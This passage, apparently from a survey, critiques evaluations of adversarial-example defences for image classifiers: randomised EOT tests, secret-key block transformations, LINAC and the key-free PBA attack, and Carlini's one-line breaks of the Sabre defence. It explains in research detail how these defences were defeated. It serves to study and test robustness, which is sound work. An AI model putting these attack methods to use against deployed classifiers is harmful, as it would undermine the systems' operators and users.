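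$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2 .$$

Guesmi and Shafique's theorem limits how well an alteration computed for one filter works on the others. But the defence has only four trained filters, so an attacker who knows them can compute all four gradients and average them without sampling error. The theorem does not cover that attacker. They also report 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on one ImageNet model, but in that test the attacker knew the classifier and did not know there was a defence. The relevant tests are the EOT and BPDA attacks they also ran. The lesson from Imagenette applies especially to these, because DRIFT deliberately creates the disagreement between gradients that made the usual EOT attack fail there.

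*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a different criticism, arguing that EOT is really a transfer attack. EOT prepares an image against the average of all random draws, but the defence then classifies that image with one new draw, so an attacker who knew the draw in advance could craft a stronger attack.

Whether this is a fault in the evaluation depends on the threat model. If the defence makes a fresh, secret draw for each image, an attacker can only optimise for the average over draws, as EOT does. If the attacker can predict the draw, the evaluator should fix the randomness and attack that one version. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, average accuracy understates the risk. For example, when an alteration fools the defence on 30% of draws, accuracy on that image is 70%, but the attacker has a $1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%$ chance of at least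 one success in ten tries. Sitawarin and colleagues noted that such an attacker may be more realistic in some settings but set this case aside. A paper on a random defence therefore has to state the distribution of the transformations, whether the attacker knows the draw, and how many tries are allowed.

Some recent evaluations provide more detail. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), on a defence against attackers who see only the model's scores, gives results for EOT with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 samples. With up to ten samples, the attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one older random defence and 70% against two others, and the new defence lowered the success rate by at least about 45%. Readers can see how the result changes as the attacker averages over more samples, although on Imagenette a fourfold increase did not improve a badly designed attack.

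*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a randomised defence for CIFAR-10 with 86.81% accuracy on unaltered images and 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps and five EOT samples. The paper cites two results as signs that the defence's gradients are informative. Accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only reduces accuracy to 81.81%, while AutoAttack's random mode reduces it to 76.63%.

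The tuned defence on Imagenette would have seemed robust on much the same evidence. Accuracy under the usual EOT attack fell with every increase in steps, from 82% to 73% to 72%, and that attack was more effective than the whole AutoAttack suite, which includes Square Attack. But a stronger attack, which needed more than a thousand steps, showed that the defence's robust accuracy was at most 6.34%. The newer defence may be far stronger, but a 100-step PGD attack is not enough to establish whether it is.

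## Defences that transform images with a secret key

A keyed defence draws one transformation before training, keeps it secret and applies it to every image, whereas a random defence such as BaRT draws new transformations for each image. The secret is the key, and the attacker may know everything else, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Without the key, an attacker cannot compute the classifier's input. Their developers hoped that keyed defences would also prevent attackers from obtaining useful gradients.

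### From shuffled images to shuffled blocks

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, shuffled all 784 pixels of each image into one secret order and trained an ordinary classifier on the shuffled images. A shuffled digit looks like static to a person, but a network can still learn from it because every image is shuffled the same way. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, attacks caused errors on 92% to 100% of images without the defence and on 9% to 18% with it. Without an attack, the defence raised the error rate from 1% to at most 3%.

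Shuffling a whole photograph does far more damage, because it destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. In later tests, the method correctly classified only 65.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 9.99% of unaltered ImageNet images. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) reduces this damage by cutting each image into small blocks and shuffling values only within each block, using the same order for every block. With 4 × 4 pixel blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.55% for unaltered images and 89.66% under an attack that used randomly guessed keys.

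Their fuller study, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), compares three transformations. A 4 × 4 colour block holds 48 values, three for each pixel. Pixel shuffling puts these values in a secret order. Bit flipping inverts a secret half of them, so that a brightness of 200 becomes 55. FFX encryption also picks a secret half, but replaces each value using a scrambled table that turns numbers from 0–255 into numbers from 0–999. The defence then scales the results back to the usual range.

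The paper's main claim rests on the encryption method, which reached 92.30% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. An undefended model scored 95.45% on unaltered images, and a fast form of adversarial training scored 83.80% on unaltered images and 46.44% under attack. If the claim were right, a keyed model would lose less than one percentage point under an attack that reduces the accuracy of fast adversarial training by almost half.

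### What a keyspace measures

The keyspace is the set of keys a defence could be using, and AprilPyone and Kiya give a formula for its size. For a 4 × 4 colour block, shuffling allows

$$48!\approx 1.2\times 10^{61}$$

orders. Bit flipping and FFX encryption each allow

$$\binom{48}{24}=\frac{48!}{24!\,24!}\approx 3.2\times 10^{13}$$

choices of which half to change. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about a year to try all the bit-flipping keys, and could never finish the shuffling keys.

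These sizes are an upper limit on the attacker's work, which may be far less, partly because of how the defender draws the key. In this defence the key is a seed, a number from which a program generates the secret order. A 64-bit seed can take about $1.8\times10^{19}$ values, so it can produce at most that many of the $10^{61}$ orders. A 32-bit seed can produce at most about four billion. A paper that reports a keyspace size therefore also needs to state the seed's length and how it is chosen.

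FFX encryption uses a password as well as a key, and the password determines the scrambled table. AprilPyone and Kiya leave the password out of the keyspace and say that an attacker can assume any password. But a different password would normally give a different table, so an attacker who searched with the wrong one might fail even after finding all the right positions. The keyspace should therefore include the password unless the attacker is given it.

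A keyspace also means little if a nearly correct key is good enough. Suppose an attacker could succeed with any bit-flipping key that had at least 20 of the 24 inverted positions right. The number of such keys is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{24}{k}^2\approx 1.17\times10^{8},$$

where $k$ is the number of inverted positions the attacker gets wrong. A random guess would then work about once in 275,000 tries, instead of once in 32 trillion.

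An attacker can do better still if partly correct keys give partly correct results, because the attacker can then tell whether each change to the key improved it. AprilPyone and Kiya tested this with a heuristic search that starts from a random key, swaps two entries, and keeps the swap if the model becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. The search went through the 1,128 pairs of entries in a block ten times, so it tested at most 11,280 keys.

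| Search for the key | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random guesses, tested on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Heuristic search | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |

The figures are PGD's success rates with the key each search found. The heuristic search broke bit flipping after testing less than a billionth of its keyspace. With the key it found, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to at most about 21%, less than half that of adversarial training. AprilPyone and Kiya pointed out that the search needs the model's weights, but their own white-box scenario gives the attacker access to them. In their abstract, they still state that all three methods outperform adversarial training.

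The random search on one image was a very weak test. It allowed up to 20,000 guesses but stopped at the first key for which the model labelled the image correctly. With ten categories, even a useless key would produce the correct label about one time in ten, so the search would usually have ended after a few guesses.

Finally, different keys may have similar effects. Results for bit flipping at other block sizes suggest that many did. In these tests, the attacker ran PGD with a key they chose themselves and did not try to find the secret key.

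| Block | Values per block | Possible keys | PGD success with the attacker's own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 924 | 9.62% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | $3\times10^{13}$ | 4.64% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | $4\times10^{56}$ | 84.34% |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | $4\times10^{229}$ | 98.98% |

The largest keyspace gave almost no protection, because changes computed with a wrong key also fooled the model that used the right one. The smallest looked fairly safe in the same test, although anyone with the weights could try all 924 keys in minutes. A reader could not have determined which of these models was secure from either the size of the keyspace or the success rate of an attack with a random key.

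The block transformations come from perceptual image encryption, which hides what a picture shows while leaving it usable by ordinary software. Research in that field had already shown that a large number of possible keys does not guarantee security. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that moves, rotates, inverts and recolours whole blocks of a picture. A picture of 1,024 × 768 pixels has more than $10^{15{,}000}$ possible keys, but an attacker can try to reassemble it without guessing one, using a program that matches the edges of neighbouring blocks like jigsaw pieces. Whether this works depends on the number and size of the blocks and on how much colour they keep.

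### Outputs from the correctly keyed model

An attacker who cannot find the key may still be able to send images to the finished system, which applies the key itself. *Block-wise Image Transformation* rules this out by assuming that the attacker does not have "model output with respect to the correct secret key". Even in the black-box tests, the attacker queried the model with a guessed key, so the outputs were for a differently transformed image.

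That assumption fits only one of the two uses the paper proposes, an online service that requires each customer to supply the key. In the other use, the provider stores the key and applies it to every image, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car. Anyone who can show the car's classifier an image and read its prediction gets an output computed with the correct key.

Soon afterwards, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), by the same researchers, gave the attacker scores from the correctly keyed model. SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing the scores of slightly altered images, had succeeded on 3% of images against pixel shuffling in the earlier paper, where the attacker used a guessed key. With outputs under the correct key, it succeeded on 99.71%. NATTACK searches for a distribution of noise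 that fools the model, and its success rate rose from 0.2% to 99.90%. Both papers used the same defence, dataset and budget.

Taran and colleagues' whole-image shuffle did no better in this test, with attack success rates between 98.8% and 99.7%. Their threat model explicitly allowed the attacker to observe the classifier's output for any input, but they tested only gradient-based attacks and left the rest for future work. They therefore did not test the easiest attack under their own threat model.

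As a remedy, AprilPyone and Kiya proposed nine models with different keys. The user receives scores from one of them, the front-end model, while a majority vote of all nine decides the label. SPSA succeeded on only 8.90% of images against the best version, but it was following the scores of a model with one vote in nine. That version also gave the front-end model much larger blocks than the other eight, so that it behaved differently from them. When all nine used the same small blocks, SPSA succeeded on 58.33%. The paper does not report an attack guided by the voted label instead of the front-end model's scores.

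*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) applies the idea to vision transformers and randomly selects which models answer each query. On CIFAR-10, a single keyed transformer kept 93.78% accuracy under a gradient attack without the key, but 0.43% under Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. Averaging four keyed models raised accuracy under Square Attack to only 1.54%. When the system randomly chose three or all four of the models to average for each query, accuracy was 76.50% under Square Attack and 76.29% under the full AutoAttack suite.

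Iijima and colleagues compare this favourably with the RobustBench ranking. But the models in that ranking have no secret key, and AutoAttack often overestimates the robustness of random defences. The randomness is also slight, since there are only five ways to choose three or four models out of four. An attacker could submit each image several times and average the scores, which is EOT with queries in place of gradients. Under each of the suite's three gradient attacks, accuracy was slightly higher than the 98.20% on unaltered images. The attacks were run without useful information about the model, so the figures are weak evidence of its robustness.

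This design still depends on keeping the keys secret. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023), an earlier report on it, describes a gradient attack that failed when the attacker knew none or only one of the four keys. An attacker who had all four did about equally well with and without the random selection.

### A substitute for the unknown transformation

In the opposite case, the attacker has the weights but no outputs under the correct key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, using their own keyed defence, LINAC, and then designed an attack that needs no key.

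For each image, the LINAC defence trains a small network from scratch to predict a pixel's colour from its coordinates. After 320 steps, the network roughly reproduces the image. LINAC then gives the classifier the activations of a middle layer, 256 numbers per pixel, instead of the three colour values. The key is a 64-bit seed that sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which training uses the pixels. The classifier is trained on images transformed this way, and its accuracy is 93.08% when no attacker has altered the image.

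Rusu and colleagues specify that the attacker has the full algorithm, the classifier's architecture and weights, the training data and every setting except the key. They published their code, the trained weights and even the key so that others could check the work. They drew the key by seeding a standard random number generator with 42 and taking its first 64-bit number. This is helpful in a research paper, but if a company drew its keys this way, an attacker could find them by trying the seeds programmers commonly use.

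Guessing the key failed. Across 100,000 random keys, each tried on 100 test images, the average accuracy was about 30%, three times chance, and the best was 57%. The best key's true accuracy was probably lower than that, because if every wrong key had a true accuracy of 30%, luck alone would put the highest of 100,000 such scores at around 50%. The swapping search that broke bit flipping would not help either, because two neighbouring seeds produce unrelated starting weights.

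Their attack, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), avoids the key altogether. Let $f_{\hat\theta}$ be the defended classifier with its trained weights $\hat\theta$. The attacker puts a small trainable layer $h_\psi$ where the secret transformation would be, keeps $\hat\theta$ frozen, and trains only the new layer's parameters $\psi$ on the public training images:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

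The frozen classifier classifies accurately only if $h_\psi$ supplies inputs like those it was trained on, so minimising the classifier's loss moves $h_\psi$ towards a working substitute. The attacker then runs PGD or any other attack on the complete substitute, $f_{\hat\theta}(h_{\psi^*}(x))$, and submits the altered images to the real system. BPDA would not work here because its forward pass needs the real transformation.

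In 2018, Taran and colleagues foresaw a trained "bypass", but they expected an attacker to need the output of the secret step to train it. PBA needs only the classifier's weights and some labelled images.

For block shuffling, Rusu and colleagues used a single linear layer. Any reordering of 48 values can be written as a 48 × 48 table of zeros and ones, so the layer can represent all $10^{61}$ orders, and every mixture of them, with 2,304 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, so the attacker solves an ordinary optimisation problem instead of searching through a list of keys. For LINAC, they used one convolutional layer, which computes each pixel's 256 numbers from the colours of the 3 × 3 pixels around it. With this layer in place of the secret step, the frozen classifier was 95.35% accurate on unaltered test images, better than with the real transformation.

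The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image counts as correct only if it survived every attack method tried in that row.

| Source of the altered images | Shuffling, $\ell_\infty$ | Shuffling, $\ell_2$ | LINAC, $\ell_\infty$ | LINAC, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary undefended model | 60.65% | 90.41% | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Stronger of two adversarially trained models | 21.17% | 69.00% | 39.20% | 71.92% |
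| Ten LINAC models with the attacker's own keys | – | – | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Ten reconstruction models attacked with BPDA | – | – | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| All 23 of these models together | – | – | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| PBA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.32% | 61.23% |

The reconstruction models used a modified LINAC that outputs an approximate copy of the image, which makes BPDA possible. Without PBA, shuffling would have seemed to keep 69% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. PBA reduced accuracy to zero under both limits, within the white-box threat model that AprilPyone and Kiya had set. Rusu and colleagues did not run PBA on bit flipping or FFX encryption, so they did not directly refute the 91.48% claim. Inverting a value is also a simple linear operation, so a layer of the same kind with an added constant could represent bit flipping exactly. The scrambled table of FFX encryption would need a more flexible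 substitute.

LINAC held up better, but its accuracy figures are upper bounds. PBA used a very simple layer, and counting only the images that survived both PBA and the 23 other models could give a lower figure. Using AutoAttack alone would have badly overstated LINAC's robustness, since under PBA AutoAttack left it with 68.34% accuracy and PGD left it with 44.05%. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first alteration that fools the substitute, which may well fail on the real model.

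Rusu and colleagues interpret their results correctly. They write that LINAC "hinders" attacks, refer throughout to "apparent" robustness, and present the defence "without making any claims of robustness". They also found that PGD reduced the substitute system to 0%, which suggests that the classifier itself has no robustness and that the defence's apparent robustness comes from the difficulty of imitating the transformation. Even if the 35.32% figure were exact, ordinary adversarial training would still be more accurate at the same budget, and it needs no secret key.

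### Two conditions for a secret

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. Their example of a bad secret is a single fixed random vector that a defence adds to the network's output. An attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the returned output to recover the vector.

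AprilPyone and Kiya address both conditions. They state that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model, and that nobody can extract the key from the training data or the model.

Replacing the key in a keyed classifier takes much longer than replacing an encryption key. Drawing a new key takes a fraction of a second, but the classifier must then be retrained because it cannot classify images transformed with that key. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tried to reduce the training time by starting from a pretrained transformer. Adapting all its weights to one key took four A100 graphics processors about 15 hours, or 60 processor-hours. At that rate, giving each of 1,000 devices its own key would take 60,000 processor-hours.

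They also tried LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a few small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training took 20 processor-hours, but the resulting models failed when the attacker adapted the same public model to a guessed key and used it to prepare altered images.

| Block | Accuracy, all weights adapted | Accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 81.45% | 51.56% |
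| 8 × 8 | 80.68% | 7.62% |
| 16 × 16 | 79.58% | 0.73% |

These results are for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. As with bit flipping, the model with the most possible keys did worst. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA did not fully capture the keyed transformation, which would leave models with different keys much alike. In their experiments, using LoRA as a less resource-intensive way to replace a key removed most of the protection the key was supposed to give.

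The second condition is harder to meet, because an attacker can use the classifier itself to test guesses at the key. The classifier is accurate only on correctly transformed images, so anyone with the weights and some labelled pictures can test any number of candidate transformations without contacting the defender. The search against bit flipping did this one swap at a time, and PBA does it with gradients. Strictly, Carlini and colleagues' condition concerns an attacker who sends queries. The query attacks succeeded without recovering the key, so a defence can satisfy the condition and still fail.

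Using a different key for each image is a standard precaution in perceptual encryption against an attacker who obtains an image both before and after encryption. Kiya and colleagues recommend it for block-wise encryption. A keyed classifier cannot use this precaution because it was trained on one transformation and needs the same one for every image. One leaked pair would probably reveal a shuffle. A CIFAR-10 image contains 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, all shuffled in the same secret order, so the attacker could compare 64 examples of where each pixel moves. Taran and colleagues conceded that an attacker who saw the transformed image could easily discover the key, and relied on hardware or protected servers to prevent this.

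The papers make such different assumptions about access that their figures are hard to compare. For each defence, the table gives the lowest accuracy reported in any of the works discussed here.

| Defence | Attacker has the defended weights | Attacker sees outputs under the correct key | Lowest accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image shuffle (Taran and colleagues) | Architecture only | Yes | Below 1%, CIFAR-10 |
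| Block shuffle (AprilPyone and Kiya) | Yes | No | 0%, CIFAR-10 |
| Nine keyed models (AprilPyone and Kiya) | No | Scores of one model | 86.97%, CIFAR-10 |
| LINAC (Rusu and colleagues) | Yes | No | 35.32%, CIFAR-10 |
| Adapted transformer, 4 × 4 blocks (MaungMaung and colleagues) | No | Not stated | 78.76%, ImageNet |
| Random ensemble (Iijima and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 76.29%, CIFAR-10 |

The three highest figures come only from the defences' own developers, none of whom reports using PBA. MaungMaung and colleagues cite the LINAC paper as a way to strengthen keyed defences, but they adopt the block shuffle that the LINAC paper had reduced to 0%. Their threat model assumes that the attacker lacks the adapted weights, which PBA would need. Yet they propose installing the models on phones and cars, and they discuss what happens when an attacker reverse-engineers one.

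### The case for keyed defences

Much of modern cryptography is secure only because attackers have limited computing power. Someone with unlimited time could break any scheme that encrypts a long message with a short key. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that robustness can work the same way for some learning problems, so that adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

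The construction starts with any classifier that makes errors on a small share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, but on a much larger share $\beta$ when an attacker with unlimited computing power can make small changes to them. It then changes the problem so that every input $x$ arrives with a short digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The new classifier rejects an input whose signature does not match and otherwise answers as before. An attacker who alters $x$ must therefore forge a new signature. An unlimited attacker can do this by trying every possible signature, and so still succeeds on about $\beta$ of inputs, but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot, so the error rate stays at about $\alpha$.

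In the full version, every input has its own pair of keys and carries the public one with it, so an attacker might try to replace the public key with one whose private key they hold. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many symbols that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. For systems that cannot refuse to answer, Garg and colleagues also built a problem with two labels and no rejection. Attackers with realistic computing power cause almost no errors on this problem, while attackers with unlimited computing power cause errors about half the time.

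They also proved a converse. Under mild conditions, a classifier can resist attackers with realistic computing power better than attackers with unlimited computing power only if computationally hard problems of the kind cryptography needs exist.

The proof is somewhat encouraging for keyed defences but does not cover them. Garg and colleagues' definition allows the attacker to query the classifier, which is the access attackers used to defeat the single keyed models. Their guarantee also rests on a reduction showing that anyone who fooled the classifier could forge signatures, which cryptographers have good reason to think infeasible. Nobody has given such a reduction for pixel shuffling, which PBA defeated without breaking any cryptography. The construction also requires someone to sign each input before the attacker touches it, which does not happen when a camera photographs a stop sign.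 Garg and colleagues say that robustness of this kind for practical problems such as image classification remains an open question.

A more modest argument for keys does not require any single model to be secure. If every phone or car has its own key, an attacker who takes one apart may learn little about the others. Taran and colleagues suggested this for self-driving cars, and MaungMaung and colleagues made it their main purpose. The LINAC experiments give it some support. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the target stayed more than 81% accurate on altered images prepared on any one LINAC model with a different key, and 75.64% accurate on those prepared on ten such models together.

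But an attacker does not have to use a model from the same family. Attack images made on a single adversarially trained model, with no key and no access to the target, reduced LINAC's accuracy to 39.20% and block shuffling's to 21.17%. MaungMaung and colleagues used only the public pre-trained model and copies adapted to guessed keys as source models. Against their fully adapted models with 4 × 4 blocks, the attack that used knowledge of the defence left accuracy at 81.45%, higher than the 78.76% left by the attack that ignored it. Gilmer and colleagues call this warning sign hardness inversion, and here it means that the better-informed attack was too weak to be much of a test. A fair test of separate keys would include adversarially trained source models.

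*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) also uses a secret key, but against an attacker who corrupts a model's stored weights. The key determines how the defence rearranges the network internally without changing its function. The rearrangement needs no retraining, so the key should be much easier to replace than in a classifier trained on one keyed transformation.

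*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a fixed secret string of $D$ bits, $b^*$. The attacker knows the rest of the system and treats the string as random. The attacker considers $N$ possible probabilities, $q_1,\dots,q_N$, that any given bit is 1, gives each the same weight, and assumes that the defender drew all the bits independently with one of them. A particular string with $k$ ones then has the probability

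$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i^{\,k}\,(1-q_i)^{D-k}.$$

The key's distribution specifies how likely each key is, which the keyspace alone does not. If each bit of a 100-bit key is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, all $2^{100}$ keys are equally likely. If each bit is 1 with a probability of 90%, nearly all the probability falls on roughly $2^{47}$ keys, although the keyspace is the same.

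Averaging over such a distribution is the right attack for someone who cannot test guesses. If the key is fixed and the attacker can observe the detector's decisions, the attacker can do better, because each decision can make some strings less likely. The attacker can update the distribution after every query and design the next image for the strings that remain plausible. An evaluation that always samples from the original distribution treats the fixed key as if the defender changed it for every image.

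## The Sabre defence and the bug in its evaluation

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presents a defence meant to protect models from an attacker who knows their architecture and weights. The defence has no secret key, and Diallo and Patras released their code. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where DEEPSEC had appeared five years earlier.

Sabre first filters the input's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image. A neural network then reconstructs the input from what is left. Diallo and Patras wanted models for several types of data to be about as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs.

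On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Nicholas Carlini posted a technical re-evaluation, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, and a blog post for a wider audience, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. He found that some of Sabre's published results were mathematically impossible, and that changing one line of the code reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%.

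### Results that no defence could achieve

The most obvious error was in the MNIST results at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is half the pixel range. With that budget, as in some of DEEPSEC's tests, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. Carlini says that Diallo and Patras reported over 60%.

No filter or reconstruction network can overcome this limit, because a grey square that used to be a 7 is identical to one that used to be a 2. A random defence may label the square differently each time, but its mix of labels does not depend on the original digit, so its average accuracy is still about 10%.

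Diallo and Patras also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack in one of their tests. An attacker can always submit the original image, so robust accuracy in that test could not have been above 83%. They explained that the defence had removed noise from the inputs, which made the classifier more accurate. Carlini replied that, if so, doing nothing would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used. Their explanation for the rise may be correct, but the 94% figure still doesn't measure robustness.

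### The sanity tests

These checks were not new. Carlini and colleagues had put them among the severe items in their 2019 checklist, and all of them follow from the definition of robust accuracy. Let $A(\varepsilon)$ be a model's robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, so that $A(0)$ is its accuracy on unaltered images. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so

$$A(0)\;\ge\;A(\varepsilon_1)\;\ge\;A(\varepsilon_2)\qquad\text{whenever } 0\le\varepsilon_1\le\varepsilon_2 .$$

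On MNIST, the grey square limits $A(0.5)$ to about 10%. At a budget of 1 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so $A(1)$ is zero for every classifier that uses more than one label.

An attack gives only an upper bound on $A(\varepsilon)$, so measured results can break these rules. When they do, the attack has missed adversarial examples. A very small rise in accuracy at a larger budget may be due to chance, for example because PGD started from different random points. Evaluators can rule this out by retesting the images that succeeded at the smaller budget at the larger one. A large rise means the attack is not working properly.

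Another test compares attacks that take many steps with attacks that take one. An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes, so it should succeed more often than a single-step attack. If it succeeds less often, as it did in parts of DEEPSEC, someone has probably applied it wrongly. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. If the attack does not make fairly steady progress, its steps may be too large.

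They also recommend plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. A shorter plot could have hidden Sabre's problem. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, black can become only dark grey and white only light grey, so the digits remain readable. According to Carlini, the strongest papers claim about 95% accuracy at that budget, so a high figure would not have looked suspicious.

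The $\ell_2$ distance has a similar limit. The median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so no defence can raise the median change an attacker needs above that distance. Passing all these tests is still weak evidence of robustness, because a faulty attack can also produce a plausible curve.

### A wrapper in the wrong place

The published figures showed that something was wrong with the evaluation, and the cause was in the released code. Diallo and Patras had wrapped Sabre's input transformation in BPDA, which replaces a step's own gradient with an approximate one. The transformation already had a usable gradient, but the wrapper hid it from the attack.

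When Carlini deleted the wrapper and changed nothing else, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues had found a similar mistake in the evaluation of BaRT, where the attack used approximate gradients for transformations that had exact ones.

The wrapper was in the code that defines the defended model, so any gradient attack used in place of PGD would have received the same misleading gradients. This applies to every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one gradient-free attack for this reason. If it succeeds where gradient attacks fail, the gradients are probably misleading.

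### The defence changes

Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the bug. They replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and released a new version. But the new version also contained a component that the published paper did not describe, which rounded pixel values. The code that Carlini reproduces sets the number of decimal places to

$$d=\max\Big(\min\big(-\lfloor\log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor-1,\;1\big),\;0\Big),$$

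where $\varepsilon$ is the budget the defence is set up for and $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down. At the MNIST budget of 0.3 this gives $d=0$, so every pixel becomes black or white. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 it gives $d=1$, which rounds values to the nearest tenth. The defence therefore depends on the attack its user expects, and a paper would have to state this setting along with each result.

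Rounding has no useful gradient, so this step did need BPDA, but the new evaluation did not apply it there. Carlini again changed one line, this time to put a wrapper around the rounding step, and broke the defence a second time.

Rounding alone could make a model somewhat more robust on MNIST, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across the midpoint only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and the pixels in that range are mostly the grey edges of pen strokes. Any robustness the new version had on MNIST might therefore come from rounding rather than from the filtering and reconstruction the paper describes. Testing a model with rounding alone would show how much the rest of Sabre adds.

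Rounding is much less suited to colour photographs. A value of 0.54 rounds to 0.5, but an attacker who raises it to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, so a change of 0.02 reaches the classifier as a change of 0.1. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could make about 63% of them round to a different value.

Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the new version needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks asking for the code or a description of the change, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He published when neither approach produced new information.

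The updated code arrived in late May, after the conference had ended on 23 May (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, *Agenda*, 2024). The update changed about 300 lines, which the paper again did not describe, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. It was the third version of the code to fail after a one-line change.

### Three things called Sabre

By the summer of 2024, "Sabre" could mean the defence in the published paper, the code first released with it, or any of the later versions. Diallo and Patras argued that the additions were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper had no room for every detail. Carlini objected that if the new component was unnecessary, the defence without it was the one whose robust accuracy he had reduced to 0%, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

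Carlini's own earlier work gives some support to the argument about space. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues accepted that it can be hard to specify a defence completely in a short conference paper, and suggested treating the source code as the definitive reference. But they were referring to a typical limit of eight pages, and Diallo and Patras had 19. Carlini and colleagues also wanted researchers to release the same code and model that had produced the published results, because otherwise nobody can compare new tests with the paper.

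A third possibility is that Diallo and Patras used the rounding step in their original experiments and lost it when they prepared the code for release. This would fit the statement that the first release was incomplete, and it would mean that Carlini's first attack broke a different version of the defence from the one they had tested. The published evaluation would still be wrong, because no version of Sabre could be over 60% accurate at a budget of 0.5.

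Readers can tell from the paper alone that Sabre's evaluation was faulty, and from the first code release that the defence in that code has no robustness against the attack Carlini ran. These findings do not automatically apply to a later version. The published figures do not apply to it either, so there is no evidence in its favour until researchers attack that version and measure its accuracy on unaltered images. If developers may respond to each successful attack by adding another undocumented component, the claim that Sabre is robust becomes as hard to refute as a claim with no threat model.

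### What the code revealed and the reviewers missed

Because the code was public, Carlini could test the developers' own implementation with one line changed, so differences in training, data or settings could not explain the drop to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild BaRT without its official code, so they could not be as sure that their results applied to the original. Carlini also printed the first two changes in a standard format that identifies the exact version of the file each applies to, so anyone with the same file can repeat the test.

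The reviewers could have seen that something was wrong without the code, because the paper's own figures showed impossible results. Carlini describes another defence paper, from the same conference a year earlier, which reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2.5, even though a budget of 1 already lets an attacker produce any image. That paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an MNIST image could not fool the classifier, even though almost every digit lies entirely within that area.

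Carlini guesses that reviewers do not realise how hard the problem is, and so do not find near-perfect results suspicious. He says they may also have been overworked. Few researchers check such papers after publication. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. In 2024 Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defence at a leading security conference before he did.

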